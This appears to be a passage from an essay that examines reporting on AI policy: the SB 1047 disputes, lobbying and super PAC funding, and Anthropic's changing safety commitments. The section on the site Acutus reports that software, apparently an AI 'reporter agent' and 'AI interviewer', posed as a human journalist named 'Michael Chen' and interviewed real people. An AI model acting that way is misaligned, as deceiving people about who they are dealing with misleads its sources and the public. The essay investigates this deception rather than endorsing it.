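The gap was less dangerous to open-source developers than it looked, because the bill counted even "an unmodified copy" of a covered model as a derivative. A downloaded model is a copy, so its developer would not have had to be able to shut it down. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch inside every model, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware instead. The claim that the rule would have killed open-source AI therefore fails. The firm had still found a real drafting error, which Hashim and Lovely did not mention.

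Open-source developers had a better objection, which the committee set out in its analysis even though it backed the bill. Developers would remain responsible for their models after other people had fine-tuned them, or trained them further, with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". Yet OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, about 200,000 tokens (small units of text). GPT-4's original training had used about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

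Midha had made a cruder version of this objection, comparing the bill to a law holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars their owners had modified. It was one of his better points, and Hashim and Lovely did not answer it.

### Perjury and jail

The claim about jail came in several versions. Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Andreessen Horowitz said in its introduction to the Midha interview that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator could send a developer to jail for perjury. Midha objected to criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad".

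Until mid-August, the bill required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the harms the model might cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

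Andreessen Horowitz answered that the legal test in California was "willfulness", and that officers would have to swear to judgement calls. The firm said they might be prosecuted for leaving out a dire possibility, however unlikely, and would protect themselves by listing every risk they could think of. It is plausible that officers would list every risk, but the claim about prosecution is hard to reconcile with the firm's own account of the law, under which the officer would have to know the relevant facts.

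The introduction to the interview was therefore accurate, while the sentences from Y Combinator and Midha were false. Wiener removed the perjury penalty anyway. The amended bill created no new criminal liability, according to Calvin, though existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied.

Hashim and Lovely correctly attributed the jail claim to Y Combinator and called it untrue, but they did not tell readers that the bill had carried a perjury penalty until the month before. They also made a legal error. Andreessen Horowitz had said that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability", and Hashim and Lovely objected that "this liability" applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. Wiener had said this only about the criminal liability. A company could owe civil penalties for neglecting its safety duties, even if it lied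 to no one. The June text capped these penalties at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation.

### Start-ups, federal guidance and the word "lie"

Hashim and Lovely also dismissed the idea that the bill would burden start-ups, because it targeted models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz had already pointed out that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough also counted as a developer, however little the fine-tuning cost. Wiener changed this in August by adding a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

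The rest of the firm's argument about start-ups was poor. Ramaswamy wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, but he was counting the computing power used in their original training. The threshold applied to further training of a covered model, and as far as anyone knew no covered model existed yet. He also cited start-ups that had raised well over $100 million, but a company doesn't spend all the money it raises on training a single model.

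In August several members of Congress told Newsom that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the article, Hashim and Lovely quoted Sunny Gandhi, whom they identified as a cosponsor of the bill, saying that it did not. Gandhi was right about the text at that time, but the bill as it stood on 5 June had required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's. Legislators later reduced this to a duty to consider the guidance. The members of Congress had apparently read an old version, or relied on somebody who had.

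This matters because the article's headline accuses the firm of lying, and a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Hashim and Lovely had no evidence of what Midha knew in June. The firm's August letter would have helped them, since it shows that its top lawyer knew the definition of reasonable assurance from then on. Anyone at the firm who repeated Midha's claim after that had little excuse. But Hashim and Lovely never mentioned the letter, and told readers only that the firm had not responded to a request for comment. A company that ignores a reporter's email may have answered the same accusation elsewhere, and Wiener's office was the obvious place to ask because the firm had addressed its letter to him.

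### The AI workers' letter

On 9 September Lovely reported that at least 113 AI company workers had signed a letter supporting the bill, 37 of them at companies that opposed it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), labelled an exclusive, covered the same letter that day and counted around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The two totals are compatible, since Lovely wrote "at least" and people may still have been signing. The organisers had probably told more than one reporter in advance, so the "exclusive" label means little.

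The figure of 37 is the more interesting one, because these people were contradicting their own employers, but it is also harder to verify. A reader can count the names on a letter and look them up on professional profiles, company pages and recent research papers, which usually list employers. The dates have to match too, since someone who left in the spring was no longer contradicting their employer in September. For anyone who signs anonymously, readers have to trust the organisers.

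Google and Meta had opposed the bill in letters, and OpenAI came out against it in August. Anthropic is harder to classify. Its employees belong in the total if belonging to TechNet counts as opposition, but not if only the company's own statements count, so two careful reporters could get different totals from the same list.

Even a fully verified list would show only that some employees disagreed with their companies. People who sign open letters are not a random sample of their colleagues, and these companies had many thousands of employees who did not sign.

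*Lies and deception* described the signatories as "over a hundred AI researchers at" the four companies. Axios had described them as current and former employees, and not everyone who works at an AI company is a researcher. Hashim and Lovely used the letter to rebut Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that Wiener had written the bill without serious help from AI experts, but support for a finished bill is not evidence of who helped draft it.

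### Whether the supporters faced the same test

In The Nation, Garrison Lovely set out to establish what SB 1047 "does and does not do", but he often relied on the word of the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. The bill's text at the time had a gap in its shutdown rule, and Lovely's evidence was that Wiener had never intended the rule to apply to open-source models and had amended the bill to make that clear. Lovely also wrote that the bill applied only to models costing at least $100 million, but no version set a minimum cost for fine-tuning until four days later. He cited "multiple statewide polls" in the bill's favour without saying who had paid for them or what the questions were.

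Hashim and Lovely were similarly relaxed about the supporters' interests. They criticised the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had written an op-ed against the bill, for not disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. A few sentences earlier, they had described Dan Hendrycks, who contributed to the bill, only as an accomplished AI researcher. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.

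But the same article also named two critics, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, whose objections it considered honest, so readers who wanted a better case against the bill knew where to look. Lovely also reported in some detail what Anthropic wanted changed. The company thought the state should not punish developers before any harm had occurred, and Wiener was reluctant to agree. Wiener's amendments of 15 August, the day the article came out, moved the bill much closer to Anthropic's position by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

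Transformer also published evidence against one of Wiener's arguments. Wiener had written that the bill would not burden the large companies much, since they had already promised the White House to test their models for safety. At the end of July, Transformer reported that the companies were keeping those promises inconsistently. If so, the bill would have required more of some companies than Wiener implied.

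Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them, and he wanted a future bill to concentrate on high-risk uses, as Fortune (2024) reported. This objection was not among the claims that Transformer had disproved. Midha had argued something similar in June, that the state should regulate dangerous applications and the people who misuse models instead of the models themselves. This is a disagreement about policy, so comparing a quotation with the bill's text cannot settle it. Readers who had followed the dispute only through *Lies and deception* would have had little warning that this disagreement might decide the outcome.

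### SB 53 and the federal moratorium

Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li, whose op-ed Transformer had criticised, to propose new rules. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A California State Senate press release quoted one supporter, Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, crediting both Wiener and Newsom's working group.

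In the same press release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because AI companies have to obey employment, tax, privacy and consumer law like other businesses. Russell presumably meant product safety rules, and that claim is much easier to defend. A reporter who holds Midha to his exact words should do the same with Russell, or allow both sides some exaggeration.

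While the bill was waiting for Newsom's decision, Transformer quoted a forecast that gave it a 75% chance of becoming law. He signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. The forecast correctly favored that outcome, but one result can't show that 75% was the right probability. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens, so lower scores are better. The 75% forecast scores 0.06, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. A 95% forecast would have beaten both, perhaps through overconfidence. It takes many forecasts to tell whether about three-quarters of the events someone rates at 75% happen.

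Meanwhile, some members of Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, just after Hashim's premature remark about safety advocates losing. He could have avoided that mistake by waiting a day or having a source in the Senate, but not by reading the bill.

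A year earlier, Lovely had examined the main argument for leaving AI to Congress, which the industry was then using against SB 1047. OpenAI had told Wiener that the federal government should deal with serious AI risks, and a Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company preferred a national law. Lovely objected that Republicans had promised to block any meaningful one. The moratorium the House passed partly supports his objection, since it would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. It doesn't prove that the companies were insincere, because they could have wanted a national law and failed to get one from Congress.

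## Tracing the money behind AI lobbying and advertising

Reporters can catch a lobbyist's false claims about a bill by reading it, but to find out who is paying the lobbyist, small newsrooms covering US politics rely mostly on free public records.

| Record | What a reporter can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google's and Meta's advertising libraries | The ads, the advertiser's stated name, and ranges for cost and views | Who gave the advertiser its money |
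| Nonprofit tax returns | Income, spending, officers, grants and large contractors | Most donors' names, and anything very recent |
| Federal election filings | A super PAC's donors, its payments and the races it spent on | Who funded a nonprofit that then gave to the super PAC |
| Website code | How a site works and which software it uses | Usually, who owns or pays for the site |

Even the names on ads can be wrong, because advertisers supply them. ProPublica, working with the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, found that many "paid for by" labels on Facebook ads named entities that did not exist, and that Google had stricter rules for verifying advertisers. Donor secrecy matters more than incorrect labels for AI policy, because several of the groups fighting over it are 501(c)(4)s, US advocacy nonprofits that may keep their donors' names from the public. Journalists call their funds dark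 money for this reason.

### American Edge's Facebook ads

On 15 July 2024, Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, had spent $150,000 to $190,000 since February on more than 150 ads. The group claimed in the ads that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. In many of them, it asked readers to send their representatives a template letter against "anti-innovation legislation", without identifying a bill.

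The spending figures came from Meta's Ad Library, where anyone could repeat the search. Transformer also wrote that between 6 and 7.5 million people had viewed the ads. The library counts each time an ad appears on a screen, so one person can be counted several times, and the true number was probably lower.

The evidence for calling the group "Meta-funded" was older. According to tax records and CNBC reporting, Meta contributed $38 million to American Edge in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. Transformer reported that the group received another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source it did not have to name. Meta may well have still been funding it in 2024, since the ads suited Meta's position on regulation, but no public record established that. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, replied with a statement about the threat from China and did not dispute the link to Meta. Meta did not respond.

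Even $190,000 was only 0.4 per cent of that $47.5 million, so "floods" was a strong word. But a search of Facebook ads doesn't show what a group spends elsewhere. American Edge was also about to sponsor the launch of a technology policy section at Punchbowl, a political news company, and that money would not appear in any advertising library.

### American Resolve and Targeted Victory

Zac Moffatt, co-founder of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, runs the super PAC Leading the Future with the Democratic operative Josh Vlasto. Nathan Leamer, a former vice-president of Targeted Victory, is executive director of Build American AI, the super PAC's 501(c)(4) affiliate. In January 2026, Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examined the Digital First Project, through which Leamer had commented on technology policy for years.

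Digital First called itself a nonprofit but did not exist as a legal entity. Leamer told Transformer that it was a project within American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) that another Targeted Victory vice-president had set up in 2022. American Resolve's tax returns are on Nonprofit Explorer, a free database:

| Year | Received | Spent | Paid to Targeted Victory | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 | 75% |
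| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 | 86% |
| 2024 | Not reported in the article | $157,500 | No breakdown | Unknown |

These are the nonprofit's own figures, so the payments are well documented. The headline's present tense is less well supported, because the latest detailed return covered 2023. "Most of its money" also describes American Resolve's spending better than its income. Targeted Victory got about 52% of what the nonprofit took in over the two years, because American Resolve left nearly $390,000 unspent.

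Transformer inferred that American Resolve "appears to be a channel for funding Targeted Victory itself". The returns list the payments as being for "media consulting placement" and "media and field services", and a firm that places advertising usually passes much of the money on to whoever runs the ads. The returns don't show how much Targeted Victory kept.

The connections between the people are firmer. A Targeted Victory partner now runs American Resolve, and American Resolve's secretary, a former managing director of Targeted Victory, is now president of Build American AI. The article's weakest part is its suggestion about TikTok. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, and Digital First ran anti-TikTok ads the following year. The timing is suggestive, but American Resolve's donors are secret and no record connects Meta's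 money to those ads.

Targeted Victory did not respond to Transformer. In his statement, Leamer did not dispute the figures but accused Transformer's own funders of an "ideological crusade". The article included the accusation and linked to a list of those funders.

### Build American AI's 500,000 supporters

Build American AI said in February 2026 that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates". Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported that the group said it had built the list through online petitions and "digital outreach". In March, Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reported that, according to Google's and Meta's data, the ads that collected sign-ups had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and had 10 to 12 million views.

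Transformer wrote that the ads appeared to be the main way the group had built its list. If the ads produced all 500,000 sign-ups from their 10 to 12 million views, that would be one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. Leading the Future's leaders had recently claimed close to a million supporters, which would be about one for every 11 views. Online ads usually get a far weaker response, so many of the names may have come from somewhere else, or the group may have exaggerated the total. Representatives of Build American AI and the super PAC did not address Transformer's questions.

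The wording of the ads is better evidence that the list is a poor measure of support. Some were appeals to help "beat China", and one read "Congress must act now", which someone who wanted strict regulation might happily sign. Transformer accepted that plenty of the supporters were real people, but could not tell how many were committed to the group's aims.

The article also criticised Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safety rules, for presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic. A month later, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Public First Action had over $50 million in cash. Anthropic had disclosed a gift of $20 million, so at least $30 million came from undisclosed gifts.

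### Election filings and Transformer's tracker

Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). This is how reporters know that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, a figure cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. Transformer runs an online campaign finance tracker whose committee pages use the FEC's identification numbers, so readers can trace a figure in an article to the committee's official filings.

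The filings are also a check on what super PACs announce. Axios wrote in February 2026 that Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million. In June, the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, put the total at $75 million. Pledges probably account for the difference. In October, Hashim and Irwin wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that Brockman had "pulled a $25m donation". This was presumably a second instalment, since the couple's first $25 million had already arrived.

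Filings can even set rough limits on dark money. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future ended June with $31.5 million, after moving $20 million to two affiliated super PACs. If Leading the Future had raised $75 million, it could have used at most $23.5 million for everything else, including funding Build American AI. So more than half of Build American AI's cash probably came from donors it has not named.

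Hashim and Irwin read the next set of filings as bad news for the super PAC:

- Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September.
- It and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had more than $20 million left.
- They had spent $8.2 million of that against Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored a state AI safety law and lost his race for Congress.
- They had recently given $200,000 of support to a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

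The filing shows conclusively that donors stopped giving, which is striking. "Dire straits" is harder to accept as a description of a network with $20 million to spend in under three weeks. Hashim and Irwin also described the safety groups as "willing to outspend" Leading the Future, but the sums they listed for those groups totaled less than $9 million, excluding earlier spending and Public First Action's large reserves. They attributed the super PAC's troubles mainly to voters' desire for regulation. That may be right, but the filing can't establish why donors stopped giving.

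One of Hashim and Irwin's totals is also hard to reconcile with another outlet's. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) had already counted more than $28 million by early September. If the network spent another $4.65 million in the month before Hashim and Irwin wrote, as they reported, its total should have been well over $30 million. The two outlets may have counted different committees or kinds of spending, and neither explained its method.

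A filing lists the candidate and the cost, but reporters have to check advertising libraries to see what an ad said. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. She found that Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, promoted a Democrat in Utah as someone who "fought back against MAGA". Another ad praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

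Failing to find spending doesn't prove there was none. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* looked for spending by Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) behind a planned $100 million campaign, and found none "as far as we can tell". In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* connected the group to campaigns in which influencers had probably taken money for posts on X. Payments for posts that don't support or oppose a candidate generally don't have to appear in election filings.

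### From a strange email to a super PAC

In his April 2026 Model Republic investigation of the news site Acutus, Johnston tried to connect an email to the super PAC's money through several links, some much stronger than others. A link is documented if a record establishes it directly, inferred if it follows from the records by a short and plausible step of reasoning, and circumstantial if the facts fit it but also fit other explanations.

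The email from "Michael Chen" concerned an AI bill in Tennessee. It included the full title of an article that supposedly did not exist yet, offered only a written interview and came from a generic address. Johnston found no trace of a reporter by that name at Acutus. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, then disclosed in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that "Chen" had emailed it in February. Acutus had therefore approached at least one other critic of the industry besides Encode.

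#### The detector and the site's records

Pangram, the AI detector that Johnston used, classified only three of the site's 94 articles as human-written. Johnston wrote that its maker "credibly claims" the tool almost never flags human writing as AI, but he cited no independent test.

An ordinary error rate could not explain the result, though. If people had written all 94 articles and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it would have flagged about five, but it flagged 91. This assumes that the errors are independent, and a detector might repeatedly misclassify a site's formulaic, press-release prose. The detector's "partially AI-generated" label could also describe an article that a person wrote and then tidied up with a chatbot. And a detector can't identify who used the AI, or for whom.

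The site's own records are much stronger evidence. One of its web addresses gave any visitor the full database of stories, with a log of each story's automated review. An AI reviewer had checked the articles for accurate quotations, sources and house style, and proposed corrections. It had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the operators published them anyway. The median time between resolving the first and last corrections was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later.

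Some entries contained a field called "aiOriginalText" beside the suggested edit. Johnston argued that the name makes sense only if AI wrote the first draft. This is the natural interpretation, since the same software has a button for generating drafts. But the operators can change the site at any time, so later readers may have to rely on his screenshots and his recreation of the editing form.

Johnston was less careful about the interviews. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, had written on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus. Johnston stated that Fuller had been talking to software pretending to be human. The site's code makes that likely, but in the post, as Johnston quoted it, Fuller did not say how the interview took place.

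#### The client list

The evidence connecting Acutus to the super PAC begins with Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or retweeted two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes and took an unusual interest in New Hampshire, where he is based.

The subjects Acutus covered matched the interests of several Novus clients. The most specific clue came from an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, which manage drug coverage for insurers. The article's internal source log listed "PhRMA statements", although the published text quoted nobody from PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group and a Novus client. But PhRMA publishes many statements, so anyone could have used one. Novus might have run Acutus or been one of several customers.

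Novus also listed Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. But the client list has no dates, sums or descriptions of the work. Targeted Victory also has many other clients. Siviq's *Targeted Victory LLC*, a page in a database of nonprofit tax returns, lists nine that paid it $26.6 million in total, including more than $10 million from the conservative legal group Judicial Watch. Only about 15% of the articles on Acutus were about AI, so even if Targeted Victory had paid Novus to place stories there, it could have been acting for someone other than Leading the Future.

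| Link | Main evidence | Grade when published |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafted and reviewed the articles | Site code and review logs | Documented |
| "Michael Chen" was software | Code for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent" | Inferred |
| Novus ran Acutus | Hynes's posts and quotation, clients' interests | Circumstantial |
| Targeted Victory was a Novus client | Novus's website | Documented, but not the work or the dates |
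| Leading the Future paid for Acutus | Shared talking points and the links above | Circumstantial |
| Brockman funded Leading the Future | Election filings | Documented |

The documented links don't make the circumstantial ones stronger. If a reader thought it 70% likely that Novus ran the site and, given that, 50% likely that Leading the Future was paying, the probability of both would be only 35%.

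#### What the replies changed

Leading the Future responded on X after the article came out, in a statement quoted by Obsolete. The group denied using Acutus or having known about it, but said that a "third-party vendor" appeared to have used it "without our knowledge" and that the group had ended the vendor's contract.

Leading the Future's statement is the most important later evidence because it confirms a connection for which Johnston had only circumstantial evidence. A vendor working for the super PAC had apparently used Acutus. Leading the Future did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used the site for, and it denied having known. Johnston's claim about funding remained unproven. If he had asked the super PAC before publishing, he might have been able to press it to name the vendor.

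The article's web address on Model Republic's own site contains a different headline, in which the super PAC "appears to be using" Acutus. That wording is closer to what Leading the Future later admitted than the published headline's "appears to be funding it".

Follow-up articles mostly repeated Johnston's evidence, with varying caution. Futurism called the links to OpenAI "not a smoking gun", while PauseAI wrote that the "trail of ownership" appeared to lead back to the company. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reported that by August 2026 Acutus was still online but had published nothing since the investigation. It also reported that OpenAI and the super PAC had distanced themselves from the site, but it had no response from Novus and no new evidence about who owned the site.

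In September, Lovely wrote in Obsolete that Johnston had "caught Build American AI paying a contractor" that used AI journalists. But Johnston had not found a payment, and the super PAC's statement did not mention Build American AI.

Other reporters have been more willing to leave a site's owner unidentified. Huo's (2026) NPR report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, described a group of sites as "of unknown origin". Science Feedback's *Slay News' Frank Bergman isn't a real person* examined a misinformation site's domain registration and advertising codes. Two sites with the same code may be sending their advertising income to the same account, which is better evidence of common ownership than a shared opinion. Johnston's article mentions neither check.

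Model Republic was more careful in its November investigation of influencers. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, wrote that more than 80 influencers had "likely been paid", published the data, and stated that only one post was both labeled as an ad and explicit in naming Build American AI.

### Whether it is OpenAI's super PAC

OpenAI rejects Johnston's description of Leading the Future as its super PAC. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

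Reporters can check the denial about donations to super PACs against election filings, where they have found donations from the Brockmans but not from the company. But OpenAI could have given money to Build American AI without the public knowing, which made text messages from Leamer newsworthy. In June, Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that he had written on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though he dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

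Leamer was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent a donor, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. He named OpenAI in one message and described the corporate funders' influence in another. Transformer's subheading combined the two, which made it seem that he had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Transformer that neither the group nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. OpenAI's statement can be true even if the Brockmans' money ended up there, because the super PAC they funded had given the nonprofit $500,000 by the end of 2025. Unless Build American AI discloses its donors, readers can't tell whether Leamer or the spokespeople were right about OpenAI.

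OpenAI acknowledged that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the super PAC, but said he was not currently involved. Transformer also pointed out that Build American AI endorsed a strong Illinois AI bill shortly after OpenAI did. The endorsement could reflect OpenAI's influence, or the group could have been adjusting to a bill that had already passed.

Lovely made the case against OpenAI's denials in Obsolete on 10 September, relying mostly on other people's reporting. Brockman had told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which is hard to reconcile with giving in a personal capacity. A Washington AI policy strategist said that congressional offices routinely described Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. A former OpenAI lawyer wrote online that Lehane could shut the super PAC down and asked to be corrected if this was wrong. Lovely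 noted that nobody had corrected the lawyer, but the lack of a correction on social media is weak evidence for the claim.

The handful of posts support Lovely's point that Brockman's money could give OpenAI influence in Washington whether or not the company directed how the super PAC spent it, but they can't establish the broader claim in his headline that only OpenAI's employees seemed to believe the company. Lovely also misdated Leamer's text to June, the month Transformer published it, and gave OpenAI less than a day to answer his questions.

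Lovely attributed the denials to OpenAI's need to keep its researchers, who are scarce and disliked the super PAC's tactics, from feeling responsible for it. He had no inside account of the company's motives. But Hashim and Irwin reported that Brockman withdrew his further $25 million within weeks, after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. This suggests that Lovely was right about how much the employees' opinion mattered.

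## Testing AI companies against their own safety promises

Frontier AI companies made most of their early safety promises voluntarily, so a reporter who finds a broken one usually can't point to a law or a court ruling. But the promises are public, which makes this work a lot like checking a lobbyist's claims against a bill. It takes four steps:

1. Find the promise, with its exact wording and date.
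2. Find out what the company did, and when.
3. Check whether the company changed the promise in between, and whom it told.
4. Ask the company.

The third step is easy to get wrong because a company can rewrite its policy, and a web search tends to return only the latest version.

### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, on 22 May 2025. The same day, Lovely published an exclusive in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. He wrote in the subheading that the company had released a model it classified as risky "without meeting requirements it previously promised".

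The requirements came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The policy uses AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) placed its existing models at ASL-2 and described ASL-3 models as ones that might, for example, substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It had not yet defined ASL-4 but committed to do so "by the time we reach ASL-3". In a more detailed passage, it promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and develop tests for early signs of them before training any model beyond the point at which that model triggered the ASL-3 tests.

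Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Lovely wrote that the current policy still did not publicly define ASL-4. The policy had changed three times by then:

| Date | Event | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Version 1.0 | Anthropic makes the promise |
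| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards, and Anthropic stops fixing its tests in advance |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 | Anthropic withdraws the promise |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 | None, but Anthropic narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 22 May 2025 | Release of Opus 4 | |

Anthropic had withdrawn the promise 52 days before the release. In the changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote, "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". Its reason was that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

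This entry is the best evidence for Lovely's headline, but his article neither quotes nor dates it. Asked about the promise, Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed Lovely to the October 2024 revision, which came more than five months before the explicit withdrawal. After publication, Lovely added a note saying that a document linked from Anthropic's website did discuss the change.

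Anthropic's second reply, also sent after publication, damaged the story more than the first. The company correctly said that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. One describes a model that could enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Lovely had a hint that such thresholds existed, because he quoted Anthropic's announcement that it had "ruled out" Opus 4 needing ASL-4 protections, which the company could hardly have done without some idea of what would require them.

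Lovely left in the sentence saying that the policy did not define ASL-4. Further down, he added Anthropic's reply and answered that the thresholds came without the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise had also covered. His answer is correct, but it is a much smaller claim than his original one. Anthropic had also explained in October 2024 that it no longer wanted to specify tests in advance because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed often.

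It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke the promise or only withdrew it. A reader of the Obsolete article on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Anthropic called its ASL-3 measures "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. This isn't a complete defence, because the 2023 promise depended on when a model triggered the tests, which Anthropic had deliberately designed to trigger early. If Opus 4 triggered them in training before 31 March, Anthropic may have broken a promise that was still in force. Lovely wrote about the release date but did not report when the training took place, so his article can't settle the question.

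"Backpedalling" is still a fair word for Anthropic dropping its promise to define each level before reaching it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that it would update the policy, and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". But the promise was its way of handling that uncertainty, so dropping it was more than a minor update.

The word "quietly" is about half fair. Anthropic had promised to record changes in the policy document, and it did. But in its online summary of the policy's history, Anthropic calls the March 2025 changes "minor updates" and gives the new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced. The summary's July 2026 entry is better because it gives both the old rule and the new one. Anthropic no longer has to share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff and must instead share them with at least 200 employees.

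Lovely mentioned the update of 14 May but not what was in it. In that update, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the larger danger was many users bypassing the model's safeguards. The update may have been the better story, because it affected the protection of an existing model, whereas the ASL-4 promise was about future ones.

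The article tested a second promise less successfully. TIME had reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic accountable, would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Lovely found only four directors on Anthropic's website and wrote that the trust appeared to have fallen short. That count shows that the board had a vacancy, but not how many of the four directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic had not answered his question about this when he published.

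His broader worry, that voluntary commitments weaken as competition grows, has held up better than some of the details. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with putting ASL-3 safeguards in place, but thought it was now "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had changed requirements "when inconvenient". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group more concerned with AI's present harms, was harsher, saying in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping its "veneer of safety".

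### The promises to the White House

In July 2024, Transformer published Lynette Bye's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review of promises that leading AI companies had made jointly a year earlier. The text of the promises had not changed since, but it was so vague that Bye often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word.

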